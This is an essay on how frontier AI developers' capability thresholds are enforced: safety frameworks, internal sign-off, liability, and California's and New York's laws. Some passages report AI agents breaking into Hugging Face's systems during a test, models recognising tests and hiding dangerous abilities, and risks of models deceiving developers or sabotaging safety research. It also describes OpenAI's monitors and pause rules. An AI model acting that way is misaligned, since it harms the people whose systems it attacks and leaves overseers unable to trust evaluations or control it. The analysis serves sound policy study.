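# Who enforces the consequence when an AI model crosses a capability threshold

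## What is supposed to happen when a threshold is crossed

The companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models publish safety frameworks, which describe what they will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, described in advance, at which the developer is supposed to take extra measures before going further. Developers worry most about models that can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, or act or do AI research with little human involvement. The first frameworks appeared in 2023, and most began as voluntary promises.

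### From a test to a finding

*Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, weighs training compute, estimated risk and capability as bases for a threshold. The computing power used in training is easy to measure, but a small model can be dangerous and a large one harmless. Estimated risk, meaning the probability of a harm together with its size, would be the most direct measure, but AI lacks the decades of failure data that aviation regulators have when they use it. Capability is a compromise between the two. Anthropic's threshold for weapons, reproduced in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), is typical. A model crosses it when it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use such weapons.

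The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "if-then commitment" for a developer's promise to apply stronger security, limits on use, or monitoring if a model has a particular ability. Crossing the threshold does not in itself bar release. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes two thresholds in sequence. The first is whether the model has a dangerous ability. If it does, the developer then judges whether the risk that remains after safeguards (filters, monitoring, protection against theft) is low enough to go on.

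The evidence comes from evaluations such as question sets, simulated attacks, and trials in which novices attempt a task with and without the model. Developers often run cheap tests first and expensive ones only if the cheap ones show warning signs. Someone then has to use the results to make a threshold determination, a formal finding that the model has reached the threshold or that the developer cannot rule this out.

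The second kind of finding has become common because it is far easier for a test to show that a model has an ability than to show that it lacks one. If a model fails a simulated attack ten times out of ten, its true success rate could still be as high as about 31 per cent, the upper limit of the 95 per cent Clopper–Pearson interval. More runs would narrow the range, but only for the prompts, tools and computing budget that the testers used. A model trained to refuse harmful requests may also fail a test despite having the ability. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so that a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release.

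Developers therefore build in a safety margin. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to test after every fourfold increase in effective computing power (a measure that also counts better training methods) and to set its warning threshold at about a sixth of the level it considered dangerous. In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices with biological weapons. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* explains that the company applied a stricter standard to one of these models, Claude Opus 4, than it was sure the model needed, and kept the option of relaxing it if further tests were reassuring.

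This is sensible when a false alarm costs some sales and a missed crossing might lead to deaths. But nobody can rule anything out completely, so the person making the finding has to decide how much doubt is enough to treat a threshold as crossed. In February 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, while conceding that a crossing was hard to rule out with confidence.

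### What can follow

Delay, the first of three consequences that matter here, means postponing or halting a model's training, internal use or release. It gives the company time to build safeguards, but it is expensive enough that Anthropic promised in its 2023 policy to manage its finances so it could afford a pause. Delay does not restrain a rival with an equally capable model, or stop a thief from copying the model's weights, its numerical parameters, from the company's servers.

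Access restriction limits who may use a model, or which of its abilities they may use, while letting useful work continue. In 2023, Anthropic gave the example of limiting a biology capability valuable for cancer research to a small group of vetted researchers. But users sometimes get around filters by rephrasing a request or splitting it into harmless-looking steps, and the developer can no longer control access once the weights are public or stolen.

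External notification means telling a government, another company or the public about a finding or an incident. It can give software makers time to repair weaknesses and give an authority a reason to use any powers it has, but it stops nothing on its own. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the non-profit and an expert panel grade nine developers, recommends that OpenAI commit to notifying authorities when a model crosses a threshold.

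All three work differently depending on whether the danger begins at release. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without release, and it can involve the same abilities with fewer people watching. Anthropic separated "deployment risks", which come from active use by customers or staff, from "containment risks", which come from merely possessing the model, because it could be stolen or escape human control during internal use. OpenAI draws a related distinction between its High and Critical levels. At High, it requires safeguards against misuse before release and security controls during development. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. A framework that only delays launch would leave internal use unchanged.

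### Where the frameworks came from

Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, drawing on work by the research group now called METR. It modelled its levels loosely on the US biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens, and it pledged to pause training or delay release whenever it could build models that it could not yet make safe.

The idea became an industry promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, lists sixteen companies that agreed to publish a framework. They promised to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable unless reduced, and to write down what they would do if a model reached one. In the extreme, they committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The commitments are voluntary and contain no penalty.

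Four more companies joined later. By December 2025 METR counted twelve developers with a published framework:

- Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere and G42
- Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta and Microsoft
- Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI

Of the twelve documents, nine contain capability thresholds, nine contain conditions for halting a release, and eight contain conditions for halting development. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six other signatories, including Mistral and Zhipu, had published no framework. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute still found none at Mistral or Zhipu (now Z.ai), and found none at Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek. It also judged that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally.

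### Five powers

Enforcing the framework involves five powers, and a different body could hold each one. Under the Seoul commitments, the company keeps nearly all of them.

| Power | What the holder decides | Holder under the Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the threshold | Which ability, at what level, calls for extra measures | The company, with input from trusted actors, including its home government "as appropriate" |
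| Making the determination | Whether this model has reached that level, or may have | The company, which should consider outside test results as appropriate |
| Choosing the consequence | Delay, access restriction, notification or some mixture, and for how long | The company, following processes it wrote itself |
| Checking | Whether the company did what it chose to do | The company, which also reports publicly and explains how outsiders take part, "if at all" |
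| Punishing failure | What happens to a company that did not | Nobody |

Governments have made some moves towards these powers. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records that 27 countries agreed at the Seoul summit to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, which would give states a part in the first power. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, which bears on the last. Less is in place for the powers in the middle of the table. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable, and no standardised outside audit of whether developers follow their frameworks.

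### Two weeks before launch

A hypothetical case shows how the powers depend on each other. A company plans to launch a model on the 15th of the month. On the 1st, its security testers report that the model broke into a simulated corporate network and completed the attack without human help in one of ten attempts. None of the company's earlier models had done this. The company's year-old framework requires strong safeguards before the release of any model that can complete an attack on a well-defended network.

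The first argument is about the threshold. The simulated network had no human defenders, so was it well defended? The people answering that question wrote the sentence, and they can rewrite it. (Rewriting is normal: METR's *Published company policies* lists seven revised versions of Anthropic's policy between October 2024 and May 2026, and revisions can tighten a rule as well as loosen it.)

A numerical threshold would leave less room for interpretation. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes one based on a simulated attack that no model completed before 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then completed it in two of ten runs, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in six. The proposed alarm goes off when the lower end of the Clopper–Pearson interval for the completion rate rises above zero. This rule is meant to stop one lucky run from deciding the matter, but a single success is enough to raise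 the lower end above zero. For the invented company's one success in ten runs, the 95 per cent interval is 0.25 to 44.5 per cent, so the alarm would go off. That would not settle whether the model could be launched, because the proposal is for a minimum tripwire, not a release rule.

Next, somebody has to decide whether the model has crossed the threshold. Some of the testers think the success was a fluke. Others point out that the model had a modest computing budget and might succeed more often with a larger one. They agree to run fifty more attempts, which will take until the 16th.

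The process can most easily stall at the step of determining whether a model has crossed a threshold, even if nobody breaks a rule. The framework requires safeguards after a finding but sets no deadline for making one. If the tests are still running on the 15th, the model launches by default. A rule that treats unresolved doubt as a crossing would prevent this, provided that someone other than the launch team could invoke it. The Frontier Model Forum lists how to determine that a model has crossed a threshold as an open question.

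Suppose the head of safety signs a finding on the 10th that the company cannot rule out a threshold crossing. The company must then choose a consequence. It could delay the launch for six weeks to build better monitoring, or launch on time with the cyber abilities blocked for everyone except vetted customers. In either case, it could also tell the government. The sales department has signed contracts, and a rival is about to release a similar model. Under some real frameworks, a rival's release can justify lighter safeguards.

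It may also be unclear who makes the final decision. The Future of Life Institute could not establish which body inside Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a deployment independently of the executives. The invented company chooses blocking and tells no one outside. Several hundred of its engineers have used the unblocked model for a month and continue to use it.

Outsiders then have almost no way to check. Customers can see that the model refuses some requests, but not the list of vetted users or the settings for large accounts. They also have no particular reason to look, because the company never published the finding.

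Three months later, a journalist discovers that the largest customer had the unblocked version all along, without any vetting. If the framework was purely voluntary, the company suffers embarrassment. If a law required the company to follow its framework, a regulator may have a case, but that case depends on the determination signed on the 10th. Had the extra tests still been running at launch, the company could have argued that its framework never required anything. Any penalty therefore depends on the strength of the earlier determination that the model crossed the threshold. A government with the legal power to stop the launch would not have used it, because nobody told it there was a reason to.

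Four positions compete over how to divide these powers:

- The developer should decide, since it knows the model best and can act fastest.
- The law should hold the developer to its own published rule and punish it for breaking that rule.
- An independent examiner should check the developer's findings and safeguards, or make the decision itself.
- A government should be able to prevent or reverse the training, use or release of a model, whatever the developer has concluded.

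## The view that the developer should decide

Under self-enforcement, the developer decides on the consequence and has its own staff carry it out. Supporters argue that a developer knows its model better than any outsider and can act within minutes, and that courts and customers will punish it afterwards if it judges badly. David Sacks, the venture capitalist whom President Trump made his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025, holds that companies should manage the risks. He has also accused Anthropic of spreading fear to obtain regulation that would damage start-ups. That accusation reflects a worry about regulatory capture. A large company can afford to comply with a strict rule that would put a smaller rival out of business, so it may have selfish reasons to ask for one.

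The claim about knowledge is largely right on technical matters. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for testing a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, at its most powerful settings and with the best supporting software available, because a determined attacker would try to get the same performance. Few outsiders get to use such a version. OpenAI treats even the results from these tests as a lower bound on what the model can do, because someone may later find a better technique. Whoever decides whether a model has crossed a threshold therefore has to keep monitoring it, and the developer already has the logs.

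The claim about speed also has some support. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI then built monitoring that no regulator could run from outside the company. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how it works. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (roughly, every fragment of a word) and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. When the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models.

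But stopping an attack in progress is different from deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI determined on 7 August that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level for cyber capabilities, and announced on 1 September that it had. An agency with the same evidence could have decided in those 25 days.

A developer's superior knowledge also depends on monitoring that it may not pay for. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every training run or test in which a model used tools. According to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, the company acknowledged that its safety assumptions had been too weak. Once it acted, however, it could stop its own researchers' work without first proving a case to anybody. Business Today reports Amelia Glaese,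 OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, as saying that work that fell short of the new requirements would stay stopped until it met them.

### Paying for harm afterwards

If nobody outside the company can stop a launch, something else has to make the company careful, and the usual answer is liability. A developer that expects to compensate victims has a reason to spend money on safeguards, and no official has to guess in advance which models are dangerous. Stopping a model before release is certain to lose sales and delay research, while the harm it is meant to prevent may never happen.

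The economist Steven Shavell set out when legal liability works in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). It works well when companies understand their risks better than a regulator would, and it saves the expense of supervising every company because courts get involved only after someone is harmed. It works badly when a company could not pay for the harm it causes, or when victims are unlikely to sue successfully. Frontier AI developers know the most about the risk, which favors liability, but they could cause more damage than they can pay for, which counts against it.

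Some arithmetic shows how much the second problem matters. Suppose a safeguard lowers the probability of a disaster by Δp. The disaster would cost H, the developer can pay at most A, and victims would win in court with probability q.

- The safeguard is worth Δp × H to society.
- It saves the developer only Δp × q × min(H, A) in expected damages.

OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Suppose a disaster would cost $500 billion, the developer could pay only $100 billion, and a suit against it would have an even chance of success. A safeguard that cuts the risk of the disaster by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth $500 million to society but would save the developer only $50 million in expected liability. If the safeguard costs $200 million, a developer that considers only its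 legal exposure will not buy it.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages in cases of smaller harm where the same conduct could have caused an uninsurable catastrophe. The developer would then pay for the risk it ran as well as the harm it did, which would lead it to weigh risks more as society does. But courts would have to estimate the probability of disasters that did not happen, and the US Supreme Court has discouraged punitive awards of more than about nine times the compensatory damages.

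It can also be hard to prove which model contributed to a harm. A victim of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used, and the attacker may have used several. Customers are an even weaker check, because the people a model harms are often not its buyers, and buyers may want the very ability that makes it dangerous.

Liability is still useful, and Shavell himself favoured combining it with regulation. It suits frequent harms of moderate size, where victims can identify the cause and the company can pay. But capability thresholds mostly concern rare harms too large for any company to compensate, and the argument for waiting until after the harm occurs is weakest in those cases.

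### Who signs

The view that the developer should decide leaves open who inside the company decides. OpenAI has published the most explicit answer. Before release, automated tests produce a Capabilities Report, which goes to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for deeper research. It then reviews a second report, on the safeguards, and makes a recommendation. "OpenAI Leadership", defined as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision.

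That person also appoints the advisory group's members and its chair for one-year terms. Under the framework, leadership can decide without the group's participation, and the group has no power to "filibuster". This prevents an indecisive group from blocking a launch indefinitely. In the previous section's hypothetical launch, testers wanted until the 16th to finish their extra runs. Under OpenAI's rules, a chief executive could launch on the 15th anyway. The group also recommends changes to the framework and leadership decides on them, so the person the framework is supposed to restrain can approve its revision.

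The board is the check on the chief executive. Its Safety and Security Committee can see the process, review decisions and demand reports, and the board may reverse a decision or order a different course. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, which at least makes it harder for leadership to overrule the group in secret.

Anthropic's policy, as it stood in 2025, required both the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive in charge of carrying out the policy, to approve the release of a model that needed stronger safeguards. They then notified the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and which can choose a majority of the directors. The trust's influence over any one release is indirect, because it works by changing who sits on the board, which can replace the chief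 executive. Requiring a second approval gives some protection against one person's haste, but both approvers are senior executives of the same company, and Jared Kaplan, who became the Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024, is one of its founders.

Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework requires a company committee, such as the AGI Safety Council, to approve a safety case before a model that has reached a critical capability level goes into general release. A safety case is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. If adequate protection proves impossible, the company "might" put deployment or development on hold.

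| | OpenAI (April 2025) | Anthropic (version 2.2, May 2025) | Google DeepMind (February 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who determines | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The company's evaluators, with outside experts where it lacks expertise |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a designee | The same two people | A corporate safety council |
| Who can overrule | The board | The board, through its ordinary power over the chief executive | Nobody whom the Future of Life Institute could identify |
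| Who is told | The board's Safety and Security Committee; staff who ask | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The safety councils, which review the response plan |
| "Will" or "may" | Will withhold a High model until safeguards suffice; the board "may" reverse | Will delay release until safeguards are ready (version 3.0 has since changed the pause commitment) | "Might" put deployment or development on hold |

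Meta, Amazon and xAI differ mainly in how firmly their policies state the consequence. In the versions METR compared in December 2025, Meta committed to stop development if a model reached its critical threshold and the company could not reduce the risk. Amazon made the development team responsible for applying safeguards once tests showed that a model had crossed a threshold. xAI described thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". All three policies had conditions for halting a release, but METR found conditions for halting development only in Meta's. Amazon and xAI had therefore not promised to stop training or internal work on a model they could not make safe.

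### How much the wording commits anyone to

METR checked whether a commitment was present. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how substantial the commitments were in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and gave supporting quotations and reasons for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

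In their ideal framework, the company first states the greatest risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. It then chooses a measurable sign of danger and pairs it with a measurable standard for safeguards. If a model shows the sign and the company cannot meet the standard, the company stops development or deployment until it can. Stelling and colleagues place this promise to stop under risk analysis and evaluation, where the median score was 17 per cent. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion in that group would still score only 39 per cent, the lowest such ceiling of the four groups. Every company scored below 25 per cent on the first commitment, defining the risk it would accept.

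Much of the weakness comes from the discretion the companies left themselves. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about important steps, including pauses, and did not make clear who had the final say or a veto. A company that promises only to consider a pause can keep that promise without pausing. Several also measured their risk against that of competitors, so one company's lower standard could justify another's.

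Stelling and colleagues scored companies' written frameworks rather than their conduct, so a score may not match how careful a company is. The scoring also involved judgement, and they concede that low scores may be natural when a field this young is measured against industries with decades of practice. But some of the gaps could be closed without new science. A developer could appoint a risk officer with a veto now, for example, and copying the best existing practice would bring a company to 75 per cent on governance, against a median of 20. Only Anthropic described a dedicated executive risk officer in any detail, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

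The results also weaken one part of the case for self-enforcement, the idea that courts, customers and journalists can judge a developer afterwards. To do that, they need to be able to tell whether the developer kept its commitments, and for most of these texts they could not. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may work better as internal tools than as a way to hold a company to account.

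### What two attorneys general obtained from OpenAI

In one case, outsiders strengthened a company's internal check without taking over the decision. OpenAI was a non-profit that controlled a commercial company when it set out to restructure in 2025. Because state attorneys general supervise charities, it could go ahead only if those of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based, did not object.

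OpenAI already had a safety committee, which it had set up in May 2024. That September, *An update on our safety & security practices* (OpenAI, 2024) announced that the committee would become an independent committee of the board, led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter. In a report on its voluntary commitments before the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) described the committee as having "the authority to delay a release". At that point, though, this authority came from the company's own board, which could have withdrawn it.

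Delaware's statement of no objection and California's memorandum of understanding, both from October 2025, made the power a condition of the restructuring. The committee stays with the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. It can require safety measures, including halting a model's release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. Its chair sits on the foundation's board but not on the commercial company's board, whose meetings the chair can attend as an observer. On questions of safety and security, the commercial company's directors must consider the mission and not the shareholders' financial interests.

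The right to halt a release that the thresholds would allow is the most valuable part, because it lets Kolter's committee act on doubt. The committee does not have to prove that a model is at the High or Critical level, or wait for the advisory group to agree that it is.

As worded, the committee's power to halt a model concerns release, so it does not clearly extend to training or internal deployment, where OpenAI's own framework locates much of the danger from a Critical model. The committee is allowed to halt a model but not required to. Neither attorney general gained the authority to stop a particular model. They can object if OpenAI dismantles the committee or ignores its orders, but OpenAI still complies with the agreement if the committee reviews a dangerous model and approves it.

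No other developer has accepted anything similar, and the arrangement would be hard to repeat. The attorneys general had leverage because a charity wanted to reorganise its assets, and Google, Meta and Amazon are not controlled by charities.

### Anthropic gives up pausing alone

A developer that sets its own consequence can also remove it, as Anthropic did when it dropped its original pledge to pause in version 3.0 of its policy, effective 24 February 2026. Anthropic now separates the measures it will take regardless of what others do from those it thinks the whole industry should adopt. It still envisages delaying a dangerous model, but only if the company has a significant lead over its competitors. It promises regular Risk Reports and a published roadmap of safety goals in place of the old pledge.

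Anthropic's main reason was that a pause by one company might make the world less safe. If careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace, and the careful ones lose the money, staff and advanced models they need for safety research. Kaplan told *Time* that stopping would not have helped anyone. Anthropic also argued that it could not say clearly whether some models had crossed a threshold, given the state of evaluation science, and that no single company could implement the strongest security measures in its plans without government help.

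Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, replied in the same article that the change showed Anthropic moving into "triage mode", because methods for assessing and reducing risk were falling behind the models. He welcomed the greater openness but worried that, without firm thresholds, danger could rise gradually, with no single moment setting off an alarm.

Anthropic's argument is good if its rivals would carry on, but it is also an argument against self-enforcement as a general system. Anthropic wrote the first framework and concluded that it could not responsibly keep the framework's most demanding promise unless others were bound too, and no developer can bind its competitors. The new condition is also harder to check than the old one. Outsiders could at least ask whether a model's safeguards met the published standard, but whether Anthropic has a significant lead depends partly on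 its rivals' unreleased models, and Anthropic makes the estimate itself.

OpenAI has had an escape clause of this kind since April 2025, with more conditions. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own. It must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Even with that last condition, two companies using the same clause could take turns lowering their safeguards. The public acknowledgement is probably more useful, since it gives outsiders an event with a known date to argue about.

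### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

In OpenAI's case, a model reached the highest level, Critical, before the company had finished writing the rules for it. Under the April 2025 framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The company wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

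On 18 August 2026, eleven days after finding that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI announced that it would change its framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) and Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) both called this a rewrite. In its own post, OpenAI used a softer word, promising to "evolve" the framework to cover safeguards across training and deployment. OpenAI then designated Astra Critical on 1 September in *Path to Astra*, which linked to the April 2025 text as the framework that applied.

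The promised replacement appears not to have been published by 18 November 2026. In late September, OpenAI issued guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes the company as still "working on a framework to codify these practices". The guidelines recommend monitoring that can pause a training run automatically but do not cover internal or external deployment.

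OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is separate from its Preparedness Framework and explains how the company meets its obligations in California and the European Union. It defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident, a much lower bar than the thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in the Preparedness Framework. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI does not deploy the model without further safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, a model "may be approved" for continued development and internal use. When announcing the document, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach. The Preparedness Framework contains the explicit order to halt development at Critical, but OpenAI has designated the newer document as its framework under California law.

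The authority to decide therefore still seems to rest with the chief executive or a designee, subject to reversal by the board, as it did in April 2025. The process around that decision has changed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before the model moves from one stage to the next. This means a model is reviewed before internal use, which a rule covering only launches would not require. The 30-minute rule for alarms goes further in one respect, since it makes stopping the default and lets staff on duty apply it without asking the chief executive. However, that rule covers incidents, and a determination that a model has crossed a threshold does not trigger it.

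OpenAI's November blog post describes the advisory group's role more loosely than its April 2025 framework does. In the post, OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group and overseen by the board's committee. Under the framework, the group reviews the reports for every covered deployment. The post does not repeal the framework, and OpenAI may not have intended a change.

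The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI maintains that the team still exists, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*. Outsiders cannot easily settle the dispute, because OpenAI's framework makes the chief executive responsible for resourcing preparedness work but sets no minimum number of staff.

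## The view that the law should hold developers to their own rules

A legislature can let a developer write its own safety framework and then punish the developer for breaking it or lying about it. Supporters accept much of the case for self-enforcement, and they add that a statute built around one particular test would soon be out of date. But they think a company that has promised to withhold a dangerous model should not be free to break that promise. A court would compare what the company did with what it wrote, without having to judge whether the model was safe, and the company would have little basis to complain that its own rule was impossible to follow.

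Ayobami (2025), in *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, accepted that developers are better placed than regulators to evaluate their models, but objected that nothing compelled them to follow their frameworks. Ayobami also wanted governments to set the thresholds, because otherwise one company might hold back a model that another would release under a looser definition. California and New York let the companies set the thresholds.

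### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The table compares the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) with the rewritten version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
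|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning | The same, if someone develops, deploys or operates the model at least partly in New York |
| Who must have a framework | Developers of such models with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including affiliates | The same |
| What they must publish | A framework covering thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, security and internal use; with each new model, a summary of its risk assessments | The same, but the framework must describe these things "in detail" |
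| What counts as a violation | Breaking the framework; making a materially false or misleading statement about it or about catastrophic risk; failing to publish or send a required document; failing to report an incident | The same |
| Who can sue | Only the Attorney General | The Attorney General; the act gives private citizens no right to sue |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |

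Both laws require the framework to describe how the company sets its thresholds and what safeguards it applies when a model reaches one, but neither requires a delay. A developer that has promised only to review a dangerous model has therefore made very few commitments that it could break.

The penalties also cover fewer companies than the duties do. A developer with a sufficiently large model but only $400 million in revenue must still publish a basic report at release and must not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk. But in both states the penalty clause applies only to developers above the revenue threshold. Even a large developer does not violate the law by making a misleading statement if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable at the time.

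Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's law lets anyone stop a release. California's Attorney General can recover money under SB 53, but the law provides for injunctions only to protect employees from retaliation. New York's law forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, but the statement lists only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people, and nothing about what the model can do. The penalty for failing to file it is $1,000 a day, plus any fees the company owes.

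This is a filing requirement, so the release goes ahead unless somebody intervenes, whereas under an approval requirement it would wait until somebody agreed. An official who is overworked or can't make sense of the evidence would therefore hold up a release under an approval rule but not under a filing rule. California's report on a new model is weak even as a filing, since the company may publish it at the same time as it releases the model.

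### The prohibitions that both states dropped

Each state had first considered a law that would have made some releases illegal even if the developer's framework allowed them. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, would have barred developers from releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It would also have barred them from using such a model for anything beyond training and testing, which would have ruled out much internal deployment. Developers would have had to be able to shut a model down completely, and the Attorney General could have asked a court for an injunction.

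Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill. Critics argued that "unreasonable risk" was too vague for a developer to know in advance what a court would forbid. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting instead that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether anyone was using a model in a risky setting.

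Newsom then convened an expert group, whose work shaped SB 53. The law firm Steptoe describes the result as narrower than earlier proposals, which had included a "kill switch" and outside audits. According to a California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft of SB 53, Anthropic supported the bill, while two technology industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it. SB 53 kept SB 1047's compute figure, so it did not address Newsom's complaint about small models, but that complaint became less pressing because its requirements for large models were much lighter.

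New York's legislature passed the first version of the RAISE Act in June 2025. It would have barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes with lawmakers. She signed the amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note from the law firm Wiley. The amendment replaced the original article with one that follows SB 53, often word for word.

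The replacement does not ban unreasonably risky releases. It also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that it dropped the annual outside audit described in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

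By matching California's text, New York spares developers a second set of rules. This may also have seemed safer politically, since President Trump had signed an executive order against state AI laws shortly before Governor Hochul signed New York's law. SB 53, the California law, does not apply where federal law overrides it, so Congress could remove California's penalties without replacing them.

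### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity, which it did as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold.

The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of violating its own framework and therefore the law. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported the accusation and OpenAI's response. The framework calls for special safeguards on some High cyber models in case the model deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project saw no sign that OpenAI had put these safeguards in place before the release.

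OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It conceded that its framework was ambiguous on this point, and it had clarified its meaning in the safety report published with the model. GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in OpenAI's tests, and the company's Safety Advisory Group agreed. But OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups that sponsored SB 53, did not think the framework was ambiguous.

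OpenAI treated doubt about the model's cyber capability differently from doubt about its autonomy. It could not prove that the model had reached the High cyber threshold, but applied the safeguards against misuse anyway. It also could not measure the model's autonomy conclusively, but it accepted the reassuring result and did not apply the extra safeguards. SB 53 does not forbid this. OpenAI wrote the disputed sentence in the framework and ran the tests, but the Attorney General would have to show in court that OpenAI broke the framework.

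The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but could not confirm or deny an investigation. It does not appear to have announced any finding or penalty over GPT-5.3-Codex since.

The argument came back in July, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. In Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has ...* (2026), Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, pointed out that the models involved had reportedly worked on their own for days. If so, even OpenAI's own reading of the framework required the safeguards. The company did not answer Fortune's specific questions about whether the models were Critical, but promised a technical report.

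### Older laws with stronger remedies

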